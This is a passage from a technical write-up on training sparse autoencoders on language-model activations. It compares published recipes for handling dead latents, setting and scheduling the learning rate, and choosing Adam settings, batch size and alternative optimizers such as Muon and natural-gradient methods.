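The last term in Anthropic's loss addresses dead latents by adding a small penalty for each inactive latent, proportional to how far its pre-activation falls below the threshold. This gives the latent a gradient on every token where it is inactive, including tokens where its pre-activation is negative and AuxK gives it no gradient. The penalty raises the latent's encoder bias, lowers its threshold and turns its encoder row towards the average activation.

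The formula in the note by Conerly and colleagues subtracts z_i, the latent's value after JumpReLU, where the formula above subtracts z_pre,i. A silent latent has a value of zero whatever its pre-activation, so their formula gives no gradient to its encoder row or bias. It could only lower the threshold, which can't go below zero, so a latent with negative pre-activations on every token would stay dead. The term's name, and their remark that it provides a gradient whenever a latent is inactive, suggest that they meant the pre-activation, which is how Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write it.

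The coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is small because most latents are silent on almost every token. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, this loss term pushes it towards firing on the other 999, while the squared error affects its weights only when it fires. A larger coefficient would push live latents towards firing on every token. The small coefficient matters less for a dead latent, because Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of a steady gradient, unless gradient clipping has shrunk that gradient to almost nothing.

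The pre-activation loss also makes up for the encoder not subtracting b_pre. The calibrated bias keeps a large offset from silencing latents at the start of training, and this loss can revive latents that die later. A revived latent probably fires on many unrelated tokens at first, because the pre-activation loss pushes it towards the average activation. The ordinary loss then has to make it more specific.

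Conerly and colleagues call the pre-activation loss extremely helpful against dead latents but give no figures. Without fuller ablations, it is unknown how much of the recipe's success comes from this loss rather than from the wide window, the tanh penalty or the calibrated bias.

### How the methods compare

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with Anthropic's method and compared them with BatchTopK. They left out the learning-rate decay and raised λ over the first 100 million tokens instead of the whole run, so that the penalty would be constant for most of training.

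On the synthetic activations with a true L0 of 11, a wide range of λ values gave an L0 close to 11, so a researcher doesn't need to tune λ precisely. BatchTopK has no such tendency, because it uses whatever L0 the researcher chose, even if that value is wrong.

They then trained SAEs on 1 billion tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and evaluated them with two measures. The first was the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder columns, which should be low when each latent represents one concept and rises when many latents include part of the same concept. The second was sparse probing with 16 latents instead of one, averaged over more than 100 tasks.

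| | BatchTopK | JumpReLU, Anthropic's method |
|---|---|---|
| L0 with the lowest decoder similarity | About 200 | About 250 to 300 |
| Decoder similarity at high L0 | Rises clearly | Rises much less |
| Sparse probing at low L0 | Poor | Similarly poor |
| Sparse probing at high L0 | Falls off | Much better than BatchTopK |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the difference to JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent. A trained BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all its latents. At an L0 of 750, some of its latents seemed to have become cleaner while others fired too often, and separate thresholds can suit both groups. Consistent with this explanation, the thresholds of the JumpReLU SAEs spread further apart as L0 rose.

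The advantage is at L0 values that are rarely used. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, where the two methods performed alike. They think an L0 of about 200 to 250 would be right for this layer, which would make the difference more relevant. But they say the decoder measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, since its curve can be nearly flat over a wide range.

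The paper doesn't include the original JumpReLU recipe, so the evidence for choosing Anthropic's method over it comes mostly from practical experience. The researcher who found the original slow never got it to work on a toy model. Anthropic's version worked there, responded to λ as expected and needed far fewer tokens.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that uses synthetic activations with 16,384 known directions, trained its JumpReLU SAEs with the original procedure. The SAEs performed well after 200 million samples, a tenth of what that procedure had seemed to need on language models. The main changes were to start the thresholds at 1.0, set ε to 1.0 and start the decoder columns at length 0.5, on activations with a mean length of 28. The benchmark also used its automatic tuner for λ.

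The result performed almost the same as BatchTopK. At an L0 of 20 and 25, the two had nearly identical F1 scores when each latent was used to detect its closest true direction, and they were close on reconstruction and on how well the decoder columns matched the true directions. The original procedure can therefore train quickly when its threshold and window suit the scale of the data, at least on synthetic activations. This suggests some of the trouble people had with it came from its very small starting threshold and window, and less from restricting the penalty to the thresholds. Testing this on a language model would require training both procedures on the same activations with windows of matching width, which none of these studies did.

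## Learning rate

Adam changes each weight, bias and threshold in the SAE by roughly the learning rate per step. The learning rate therefore limits how far these parameters can move during a run and how much one noisy batch can change them.

### Too high and too low

Take activations of length √d with d = 4,096, and an encoder row of length 1 that points in a random direction. Its pre-activations are typically about 1 in size. In the worst case, a single step moves every weight in the row by the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the pre-activation on some token x. If the coordinates of x are roughly normal, the pre-activation falls by

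```
η · Σ_j |x_j|  ≈  0.8 η d
```

In one step, a latent's pre-activation can fall by at most 0.16 at η = 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.3 at η = 10⁻³, and the larger fall is enough to take an ordinary active latent far below zero. Real steps are rarely aligned well enough to reach these limits, but overshooting downwards is more dangerous than overshooting upwards. A latent that overshoots upwards fires on more tokens and the gradient brings it back down, whereas a latent pushed below zero on every token gets no gradient to bring it back up.

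Simon and colleagues describe a failure in which latents overshoot early in training and collapse to zero, even though none were dead at the start. They write in their appendix that the learning rate alone can drive the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, with or without preprocessing. But in the sweep they cite, on synthetic data, under 6% of latents are dead at every rate once the activations are centred. They also found that very high rates made collateral death worse, because the value needed to enter the top k dropped more steeply and more live latents fell below zero with it.

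A high rate can also destabilize the whole run, which is why Gao and colleagues had to clip gradients on GPT-4.

A learning rate that is too low wastes compute and can leave L0 high. Arthur Conmy tried lower rates in the early one-layer-model experiments that included his shuffling test. They killed fewer latents early on, but those runs seemed to settle at a higher L0 without recovering more of the loss, so he used 1.2 × 10⁻³. He was unsure of the result because he had stopped the runs early. One likely explanation is that parameters move slowly at low rates. Lowering an encoder bias by 0.5 takes at least 500 steps at 10⁻³ and 10,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and an SAE that starts with half its latents firing has to make many such changes.

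A low learning rate doesn't always keep latents alive. Simon and colleagues swept the learning rate over two orders of magnitude on synthetic data. When the activations had a large uncentred mean, more than 84% of latents were dead at every rate except the highest. b_pre learns this mean slowly, and even more slowly at a low rate.

### How the best rate depends on the number of latents

Gao and colleagues trained a grid of SAEs with about 2,000 to 65,000 latents and learning rates from about 10⁻⁴ to a few times 10⁻³, and recorded how many tokens each SAE needed to converge. In the slowest series, presumably the one with the most latents, the number fell from 7.9 billion at the lowest rate to 2.0 billion at the highest. A learning rate that is too low can therefore make a run need about four times as many tokens.

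The highest rate that still converges shrinks as the SAE grows:

```
η_max ∝ 1 / √n
```

Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate on small SAEs and extrapolated the trend to large ones. Under their rule, the rate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. Going from 65,000 latents to 16 million multiplies n by about 256, so the rule lowers the rate by a factor of about 16.

They present the rule as an empirical trend. A plausible reason is that each latent in a wider SAE fires on fewer tokens per step. With n latents, k of them active per token, and a batch of B tokens, the average latent fires on Bk/n tokens. At B = 131,072 and k = 32, this is 64 tokens for an SAE with 65,536 latents and a quarter of a token for one with 16.8 million. Fewer tokens make the gradient noisier, roughly in proportion to √n, and smaller steps offset the noise.

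The best learning rate also depends on the goal of the run. Gao and colleagues distinguish between getting the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, whether or not training has converged, and getting the lowest error at convergence. They found that the best rate for convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed amount of compute.

Short runs benefit from a higher learning rate because it moves weights faster, but a lower rate lets long runs settle closer to the best values. A weight that starts 0.1 from its best value needs at least 100 steps at a rate of 10⁻³, and each noisy step after that can still move it about 10⁻³ away. At 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, the weight needs at least 400 steps but ends up four times closer.

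Suppose a small sweep finds that 4 × 10⁻⁴ is best for a short run with 16,384 latents. If the √n rule holds for both goals, the other rates follow:

| Goal | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error for a fixed budget | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Full convergence | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |

The smallest and largest rates in the table differ by a factor of 32, though they all come from one sweep. These rates are starting points for another sweep. Gao and colleagues warn that their individual fits are noisy because their learning-rate sweeps were coarse. They also fitted the rule to TopK SAEs trained with very large batches.

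Other researchers have adopted the rule unevenly. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which divides an SAE into smaller experts and sends each token to one of them, uses it to set the learning rate. EleutherAI's library sparsify does too. According to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library chooses the number of latents for each layer from the width of that layer's output, then derives the default rate from that number. A manually set rate applies to every layer. If one layer is four times as wide as another, the rule would give it half the rate, so a single manual value can't match the rule for both.

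Lieberum and colleagues, by contrast, used 7 × 10⁻⁵ for every SAE in Gemma Scope, whatever its width. Anthropic also held the learning rate fixed while varying the number of latents and steps in a scaling-laws study published alongside the April 2024 recipe, and warned that tuning the rate together with them might change the trends. If the √n rule holds there too, a fixed rate that suits the smallest SAEs is too high for the largest.

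### Warmup

The first steps of a run are the riskiest because Adam has few gradients to average. Its first step moves every weight by the full learning rate, in a direction that depends on a single batch. A warmup keeps these early steps small.

Conmy tested learning rate warmup on one-layer SAEs with 65,000 and 131,000 latents. He started at a tenth of the normal rate and raised it to the full value over 1,000 steps along a cosine curve. Each time he resampled dead latents, giving them new weights, he cut the rate to a tenth and warmed it up again. Loss recovered rose by what he called a reasonable amount, although the runs without warmup had trained for longer. He ranked warmup third among five parts of the recipe, behind the number of latents and resampling. His comparison switched the initial warmup and the warmups after resampling on or off together, so the gain could have come from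 either or both.

The rate averages 55% of its full value over those 1,000 steps, so the weights lose the equivalent of only 450 full-rate steps of movement. Lieberum and colleagues, including Conmy, used the same curve at the start of training, where it took up at most 0.1% of a run.

Published recipes and libraries differ in how they handle the start and end of a run:

| Recipe or library | Warmup | Share of the run | Decay |
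|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, TopK | None | 0 | None |
| Conerly and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | None listed | 0 | Linear to zero over the last 20% |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Cosine from a tenth, 1,000 steps | 0.1% or less | None listed |
| Naihin and Stambler | 1,000 steps | 0.4% | Linear over the last 20% |
| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | Linear from zero, 500 steps | 8% | Cosine to zero over the rest |
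| SAELens tutorial | None | 0 | Last 20% |

The sparsify library warms up the learning rate linearly over 1,000 steps and then decays it. The 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 trained successfully without warmup, though it used gradient clipping, which also limits damage early in training. Like the ramp in λ, a warmup of a fixed number of steps matters more in short runs, such as those of the vision SAEs in the table, which train for only about 6,100 steps.

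### Decay

Lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run lets the weights move quickly at first and settle later. Conerly and colleagues have used the same schedule since April 2024, holding the rate constant for 80% of the run and then lowering it linearly to zero. In a default run of 200,000 steps, the rate is below a quarter of its peak only for the last 10,000. If the peak is the best rate for a fixed budget, the SAE spends only that last 5% of the run at or below the rate that Gao and colleagues found best for convergence. A cosine decay over the whole run keeps the rate below a quarter of its peak for the last third, but the weights can move only half as far in total as they could at a constant peak rate.

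Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found no consistent reduction in the number of tokens needed to converge, so they kept the learning rate constant. This result is compatible with Anthropic's use of decay, which could lower the error of a run that stops early without making convergence any faster. Conerly and colleagues judged their changes by the final loss, but they published no comparison with and without decay. Gao and colleagues list learning-rate scheduling among the changes that could greatly improve their optimization.

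They also noticed that the number of dead latents fell when they decayed the learning rate of an SAE that had been training at the rate chosen for the lowest error on a fixed budget. They call this observation anecdotal and give no figures. It fits the overshooting argument, since the budget-optimal rate is the higher of the two and smaller steps are less likely to push a rarely active latent to a point where it no longer activates.

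Learning rate decay isn't necessary to keep latents alive, at least on a small model. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on two layers of Pythia-70M, with eight runs per layer and about 200 million activations per run. The runs used sparsify's warmup, then held the learning rate at 10⁻⁴. At the recorded checkpoints, no run had more than 3 latents that hadn't fired for 10 million activations. The training setup included an auxiliary loss for dead latents, but it was off at the checkpoints up to 51 million activations because no latent was dead.

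### Why published defaults can't be compared directly

Anthropic's published rates have moved down and then up again. Bricken and colleagues used 10⁻³ in 2023. Conerly and colleagues recommended 5 × 10⁻⁵ in April 2024 and 2 × 10⁻⁴ in January 2025, in both cases as a reasonable default for a rate that they vary according to scaling laws. It would be easy to read this as a twentyfold cut followed by a partial retreat, but the surrounding recipe changed each time:

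| | 2023 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Starting length of decoder columns | 1 | About 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Largest turn of a column in one early step, d = 512 | 1.3° | 0.65° | 0.45° |

The last row gives the length of the largest typical Adam step, η√d, divided by the length of the column. By this measure, the first change only halved how fast decoder columns could turn, and the second slowed them slightly even though the learning rate quadrupled. But the encoder rows in the January 2025 recipe are very short, so they turn much faster than the learning rate suggests.

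**Batch size.** A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows larger steps. A common rule of thumb for Adam is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. By this rule, going from a batch of 2,048 to 32,768 would justify a fourfold increase, which matches the change from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Conerly and colleagues don't give this as their reason, and with a starting batch of 4,096 the rule would explain only a factor of 2.8.

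**Activation scale.** The best biases grow with the activations, but the best weights don't. Lieberum and colleagues' learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ is therefore close to Anthropic's April 2024 default of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the weights, but not for the biases. Their activations have length 1 and Anthropic's have length √d, so on Gemma 2 2B their biases can move nearly 70 times as far per step, relative to the activations. This difference mostly doesn't affect JumpReLU thresholds, because both recipes learn the logarithm of the threshold.

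**Number of latents.** A default learning rate given without the number of latents, n, omits the one dependence that Gao and colleagues measured. For example, Li's rate of 10⁻⁴ is twice the 5 × 10⁻⁵ that Naihin and Stambler used for 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B. Naihin and Stambler's SAEs have four times as many latents as Li's, so the √n rule predicts exactly this difference. The match may be a coincidence, since both rates are round numbers and the models and batch sizes also differ. OpenMOSS's library guide, *Train SAEs*, also uses 10⁻⁴ in its example, for a run of 800 million tokens.

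### Sweeps

Because the best rate depends on so much of the recipe, many researchers search for it in each new setting:

| Sweep | Rates tried |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gao and colleagues, Gated baselines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Simon and colleagues, 2026, language, vision and biological models | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, butterfly images | 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ |

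Some learning rate sweeps don't overlap. The lowest rate in the butterfly sweep, for TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv3, is three times the highest rate that Gao and colleagues tried for their Gated baselines. The vision runs use 100 million activations in batches of 16,384, so they have few steps and need a high learning rate.

The criterion for choosing a learning rate also matters. Simon and colleagues choose the run with the lowest reconstruction error for each model and method, then report its share of dead latents. This keeps a method from looking better because a shared rate suits it. For its main vision experiments, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* instead selects the SAE whose latents best predict labelled objects in the training images. The two criteria can favour different rates. A rate that slightly improves reconstruction may also activate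 more latents or leave fewer alive, and for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs the learning rate can change L0 even when λ is fixed. Sweeping the rate together with λ, as Gao and colleagues did for their baselines, lets researchers compare runs at equal sparsity.

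## Optimizer settings and batch size

Besides the learning rate η, Adam has three settings, β1, β2 and ε. For each weight w with gradient g, it computes

```
m ← β1 m + (1 − β1) g
v ← β2 v + (1 − β2) g²
w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)
```

Here m is a running average of the gradient, usually called momentum, and v is a running average of its square. With the common values β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters only early in a run. When the gradient is steady, dividing by √v makes each step about η long, regardless of the gradient's size.

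### Latents that rarely fire

The gradient of a rarely active latent is far from steady. Suppose a latent has been silent for several thousand steps, so that m and v have both decayed almost to zero. It fires in one batch, gets a gradient g and falls silent again. At the common settings, m becomes 0.1g and √v becomes about 0.03|g|, so each weight moves by 3.2η. The gradient is then zero, but m shrinks by only 10% per step and √v hardly shrinks at all, so the weights keep moving the same way for dozens of steps. β1 determines when this movement happens but barely affects its total:

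| β1 | Movement when the latent fires | Movement after it falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32η | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.2η | 29η |
| 0.99 | 0.3η | 33η |

The later movement is risky because no new gradient corrects it. At d = 4,096 and η = 5 × 10⁻⁵, one step can lower a pre-activation by up to 0.16, so a total movement of 32η can lower it by about 5. That may be enough to stop the latent from firing on similar tokens again.

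*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) calls this effect stale momentum. In its experiments on CIFAR10 images, Adam and the related optimizer RMSProp kept killing neurons, which then never fired on any training or validation image. Gradient descent without momentum avoided the problem. The RMSProp result matters for SAEs because standard RMSProp is nearly the same as Adam with β1 = 0. Setting β1 to zero removes the drift, but the latent still jumps the full 32η at once.

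Wang and colleagues consider stale momentum a cause of dead latents in SAEs too. They write that momentum accumulates while a latent is silent, but in Adam's formula it decays, and the next step is large because v has decayed as well. They use SparseAdam, which updates the averages and weights only where there is a gradient. A latent's averages then don't change while it is silent, and when it fires, its weights move by about η instead of 32η. They found that this substantially reduced dead latents in large-scale training and consider it a core technique for scaling. Rare latents probably learn more slowly with SparseAdam, since they no longer get outsized steps.

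### Does changing β1 help?

In February 2024, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic included a change to β1 in a list of improvements to SAE training. That April, Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reported an attempt to replicate some of them. Setting β1 to zero typically improved the trade-off between loss recovered and L0 on three sites in a two-layer language model. Across all the team's experiments it sometimes helped and never hurt, so they made it their default.

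Anthropic had already withdrawn the advice by then. In March 2024 Conerly and colleagues reported that other changes, including bug fixes, had lowered their training losses, and that adjusting β1 and several other earlier interventions no longer made a meaningful difference. The recipe published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread a month later uses β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999 with no weight decay. Gao and colleagues use the same two values and found no major benefit from tuning either.

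These results are compatible, because the DeepMind team compared β1 = 0 with 0.99, which they call the default, although Adam's usual default is 0.9. The drift lasts about ten times as long at 0.99 as at 0.9. The team also found that removing the pre-encoder bias b_pre made SAEs slightly worse at β1 = 0.99 but made little difference at β1 = 0. Neither b_pre nor β1 changes what an SAE can represent, so they can matter only through their effect on training, and a recipe that already trains smoothly may gain little from adjusting either.

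### How ε can shrink the steps

Adam adds ε to √v to avoid dividing by zero. A common default is 10⁻⁸, which is harmless only if typical gradients are much larger than that. Suppose a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁹. Without ε the step would be η, but with ε = 10⁻⁸ it is

```
η · 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.09 η
```

or about a tenth of the intended size. SAE gradients get this small because training code averages them over the batch. If a latent fires on one token in a batch of 131,072, averaging divides that token's gradient by 131,072. Gao and colleagues therefore used ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many experiments and went lower for some of their largest runs to be safe. The table gives the step as a share of η:

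| Typical gradient size | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 91% | 99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 50% | 94% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9% | 62% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1% | 14% |

A large ε in Adam slows learning most for latents that rarely activate, because their gradients are zero on most steps and their second-moment estimate v is therefore small. Gao and colleagues saw no significant benefit from tuning ε further once it was small enough.

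The right ε also depends on how a recipe scales its activations. Multiplying the activations by c multiplies the gradients of both weight matrices by c², because the latent values and the errors both grow by c. Anthropic's recipes scale activations to length √d, while Gao and colleagues scale them to length 1, so at d = 4,096 the weight gradients in an Anthropic recipe are about 4,000 times larger. An ε of 10⁻⁸ in that recipe is equivalent to about 2 × 10⁻¹² with activations of length 1. Averaging the squared error over the d coordinates, as Bricken and colleagues do, divides the gradients by d. A researcher who copies ε from another recipe should check both conventions.

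### Gradient clipping and weight averaging

Gradient clipping scales the whole gradient down to a set limit when its length, computed over all weights together, exceeds that limit. It helps when an occasional batch produces a much larger gradient than the rest. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would have almost no effect under Adam, because m and √v would shrink together.

Suppose one batch gives a weight 100 times its usual gradient. Without clipping, the next step is about 3.3η instead of η, and through momentum the batch moves the weight by about 30η in total. The spike also raises √v by a factor of 3.3, so after this jump the steps are about 30% of their normal size, and they are still below half 1,000 steps later.

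Gao and colleagues needed gradient clipping at higher learning rates in their GPT-4 runs, but did not clip gradients on GPT-2 small. In the GPT-4 runs, clipping substantially affected the loss on a fixed compute budget but not the loss at convergence, as one would expect if its main benefit is to make higher learning rates usable.

Averaging the weights over steps is another way to tolerate a higher rate. At a high rate, each noisy step moves the weights back and forth around their best values, and an average over many steps cancels much of this movement. Gao and colleagues keep a second copy of the weights and update it after each step:

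```
w_avg ← 0.999 w_avg + 0.001 w
```

Gao and colleagues kept an exponential moving average of the weights with a coefficient of 0.999, which covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, or 131 million tokens at their batch size. They found that it slightly reduced sensitivity to the learning rate, and they used it in every experiment because it adds little computation. Tuning the coefficient did not help substantially. Early in training, the averaged weights were generally worse than the current ones, even after a correction like Adam's, because they still included older, poorer weights. For fixed-budget runs, they therefore reported whichever set of weights had the lower validation loss.

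### Batch size

Earlier work tended to use batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues used 131,072 for most experiments to spread the work over many GPUs. They split the weights of their 16-million-latent SAE into 512 parts. The GPUs holding these parts have to exchange data during every step, and a larger batch reduces the share of time this takes.

On GPT-2 small, SAEs trained with different batch sizes converged to the same loss when the other optimizer settings suited each size. On a fixed compute budget, batch size substantially affected the loss, though the size of the effect is not reported. Leo Gao gave a more favourable account of large batches in a forum comment, saying that autoencoders learned about as much per token with batches of 131,072 tokens as with 4,096. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trains SAEs on embeddings of scientific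 abstracts in batches of 1,024, also found that performance was robust to batch size under appropriate settings.

Large batches can be costly in short runs because they leave few steps. A billion tokens make about 488,000 steps at a batch of 2,048 but only 7,600 at 131,072, and at the same learning rate Adam can move the weights 64 times less far in total. On the other hand, a larger batch gives rare latents a gradient more often:

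| The latent fires on | Steps with a gradient, batch 2,048 | Steps with a gradient, batch 131,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10,000 | 19% | about 100% |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 2% | 73% |
| 1 token in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 12% |

With the larger batch, latents go fewer steps without a gradient, so momentum has less time to go stale. These figures also suggest how to adjust the learning rate for rare latents. If a latent gets a gradient on a share q of steps, v is about q times its squared gradient, so each firing moves the weights by about η/√q. For a very rare latent, the number of firings in a given number of tokens is fixed, but q grows in proportion to the batch size, so the total movement falls with the square root of the batch size. A batch 64 times larger therefore needs a learning rate 8 times higher to compensate, which agrees with the usual square-root rule for Adam. Common latents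 get a gradient on nearly every step, so their total movement falls by more than this when the batch grows.

### Muon and Signum

Gao and colleagues list better optimizers among the changes that could greatly improve SAE training. EleutherAI's sparsify library offers two alternatives to Adam. Signum keeps a running average of the gradient and moves each weight by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the average to choose the direction. It doesn't divide by a running average of squared gradients as Adam does, so a gradient that follows a long run of zeros can't produce an outsized step. Muon updates a whole weight matrix at a time. It computes a momentum matrix and makes it approximately orthogonal through a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration. This makes the update about the same size in every direction, so a few strong directions in the activations no longer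 dominate it.

A developer of sparsify has said informally that Muon and Signum both fixed dead latents and cut training time by about 50%, but gave no details of the Adam baseline. When the same developer used Muon to train stacks of several TopK layers on a small language model, the number of dead latents still grew with the number of layers. A slightly lower learning rate reduced the share of dead latents to around 3%. Muon can't directly revive a latent that never fires, because a row of zeros in the momentum matrix stays zero when Muon orthogonalizes it. It can only reduce dead latents by preventing deaths or by reviving latents indirectly, through changes in other latents.

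*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that Muon significantly outperformed Adam and converged up to five times faster on activations from the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its autoencoders differ in architecture from ordinary SAEs, so the speed-up may not carry over. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Muon and Adam on ordinary SAEs, using the same activations and tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer.

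*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, on two language models and two vision transformers rather than on sparse autoencoders. Both optimizers started from identical weights. Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs for the same amount of data. For the same training time, Muon led only on the vision models and AdamW led on the language models. The Muon update took more than half of the training time. Muon also lost more from poor settings. With one candidate configuration picked at random, its expected shortfall from the best result was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW.

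The extra cost could be worse for SAEs with small batches, because an SAE does little computation per token. A rough count of multiplications shows how the cost scales. Training on a batch of B tokens takes about 6ndB multiplications for a dense implementation. Five rounds of Newton–Schulz on both weight matrices take about 20nd². The ratio is

```
Muon's extra cost / cost of the rest of the step  ≈  3.3 d / B
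```

The proportion of computation that Muon adds to each step does not depend on the number of latents. For Gemma 2 2B, where the activation dimension is 2,304, Muon would nearly triple the computation per step at a batch size of 4,096 but add only about 6% at 131,072. A report that Muon halves training time is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the activation dimension.

### Natural gradients

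Adam reduces the disadvantage of rare latents but doesn't remove it. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how fast decoder columns approach their best values when the latent activations are known. Plain gradient descent learns each column at a rate proportional to how often its latent fires. If one latent fires on 1 token in 100 and another on 1 in a million, the rarer one learns 10,000 times more slowly. With Adam it still learns at least 100 times more slowly, 100 being the square root of 10,000. The analysis holds Adam's second-moment estimate, v, fixed at its expected value near the solution, so it describes the end of training better than the beginning.

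A natural-gradient method measures an update by how much it changes the model's predictions instead of how far it moves the weights. For the decoder, this amounts to

```
W_dec ← W_dec − η · (gradient of W_dec) · (E[z zᵀ] + δI)⁻¹
```

The matrix E[z zᵀ] measures how strongly each latent fires and which latents fire together. If latents never fired together and always had the value 1 when active, the matrix would be diagonal, with the firing frequencies as its entries. Its inverse would then divide each column's gradient by the firing frequency of its latent, so all columns would learn at the same rate. The small constant δ keeps the inverse stable, but it also limits the correction for latents that fire less often than δ.

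*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) comes closest to testing this change alone. Picozzi trained TopK SAEs with the correction applied only to the decoder, then matched decoder columns one-to-one with planted features. The mean cosine similarity rose from 0.167 to 0.480, with an increase in all three seeds. The improvement is large, but 0.480 is still a poor match.

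Vafaii and colleagues drop the encoder. Their model, BeFOND, finds each input's active latents by repeated refinement, so latents with similar directions compete to explain the input. They compared it with SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using d = 768, 16,384 latents and about 200 million samples. They scored the models by mean correlation coefficient, which measures how well learned directions match the true ones and has a maximum of 1. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a million held-out samples.

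| Method | Mean correlation coefficient | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 8,092 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 1,672 |
| Repeated refinement with Adam | 0.784 | 570 |
| BatchTopK, improved recipe | 0.812 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, improved recipe | 0.861 | 367 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.3 |

Most of the gap between BeFOND and the ordinary SAEs disappears with a better recipe that still uses Adam, so the natural gradient can't account for all of it. The improved recipes add learning-rate decay, a retuned sparsity and measures against dead latents. Each was run with only one seed, while the other rows average three.

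Vafaii and colleagues also compared BeFOND with two versions that replaced natural gradients with ordinary ones. BeFOND scored 0.500 after 1,000 updates, higher than either version reached after 100,000. But a separate baseline, which refines its latents repeatedly and learns its decoder with Adam, reached 0.784 by the end of training, so the gap probably overstates what a researcher would gain by replacing Adam.

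Each method was also trained on real activations, using whitened layer 12 activations from Gemma 2 2B for 50 million tokens. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND reached 0.789 accuracy in single-latent probing. Matryoshka BatchTopK, a variant in which nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation, reached 0.774, and repeated refinement with Adam reached 0.751. BeFOND needed about 6 million tokens to match Google's released Gemma Scope SAE of the same size, which was trained on 8 billion.

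Both comparisons give BeFOND advantages unrelated to the optimizer. Fifty million tokens are only about 12,200 steps at the batch size of 4,096, and Gao and colleagues needed billions of tokens for much smaller SAEs to converge, so the SAE baselines were probably far from convergence. The Gemma Scope SAE had converged further, but it was trained without whitening, and Saraswatula and Klindt found that whitening alone raised single-latent probing scores. BeFOND also needs several refinement steps for every activation and a decoder update that takes more compute, so using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily reduce the total compute for training.

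## Latents that die during training, and resampling them

Better optimizer settings keep more latents alive, but a latent that starts alive can still die under the sparsity penalty. An L1 penalty pushes a latent's value down whenever it fires, and nothing pushes the value back up while the latent is inactive.

### How the penalty silences a latent

Let f be the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and let its decoder column w have length 1. The average gradient for its encoder bias is

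```
f · ( λ − 2 · mean of w·(x − x̂) over the tokens where it fires )
```

A positive gradient lowers the bias. If the latent represents a real concept, the bias stops falling once shrinkage leaves an average error of λ/2 along w, because the two terms then cancel. If the latent's direction is useless, the average error along w is zero or negative however small the latent's value becomes, so the bias keeps falling until the latent no longer fires. A useful latent's bias can also keep falling if another latent takes over its concept and removes the error.

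The last stage of this decline is slow. Suppose the latent's pre-activation before the bias is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a batch holds 4,096 tokens:

| Encoder bias | Share of tokens on which the latent fires | Average firings per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2,048 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 93 |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.13 |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.001 |

At a bias of −5, the latent gets a gradient about once every 850 batches. It contributes almost nothing but may take a very long time to stop firing altogether.

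A TopK latent can also die during training if other latents grow until they outrank it on every token. Simon and colleagues note that a JumpReLU latent can die if training pushes it below its threshold.

The strength of the penalty is a poor guide to how many latents die. In their work on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU SAEs with 196,608 latents on Gemma 7B. These are the results for the residual stream at layer 20, at a learning rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴:

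| λ | L0 | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 93% |
| 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 99% |
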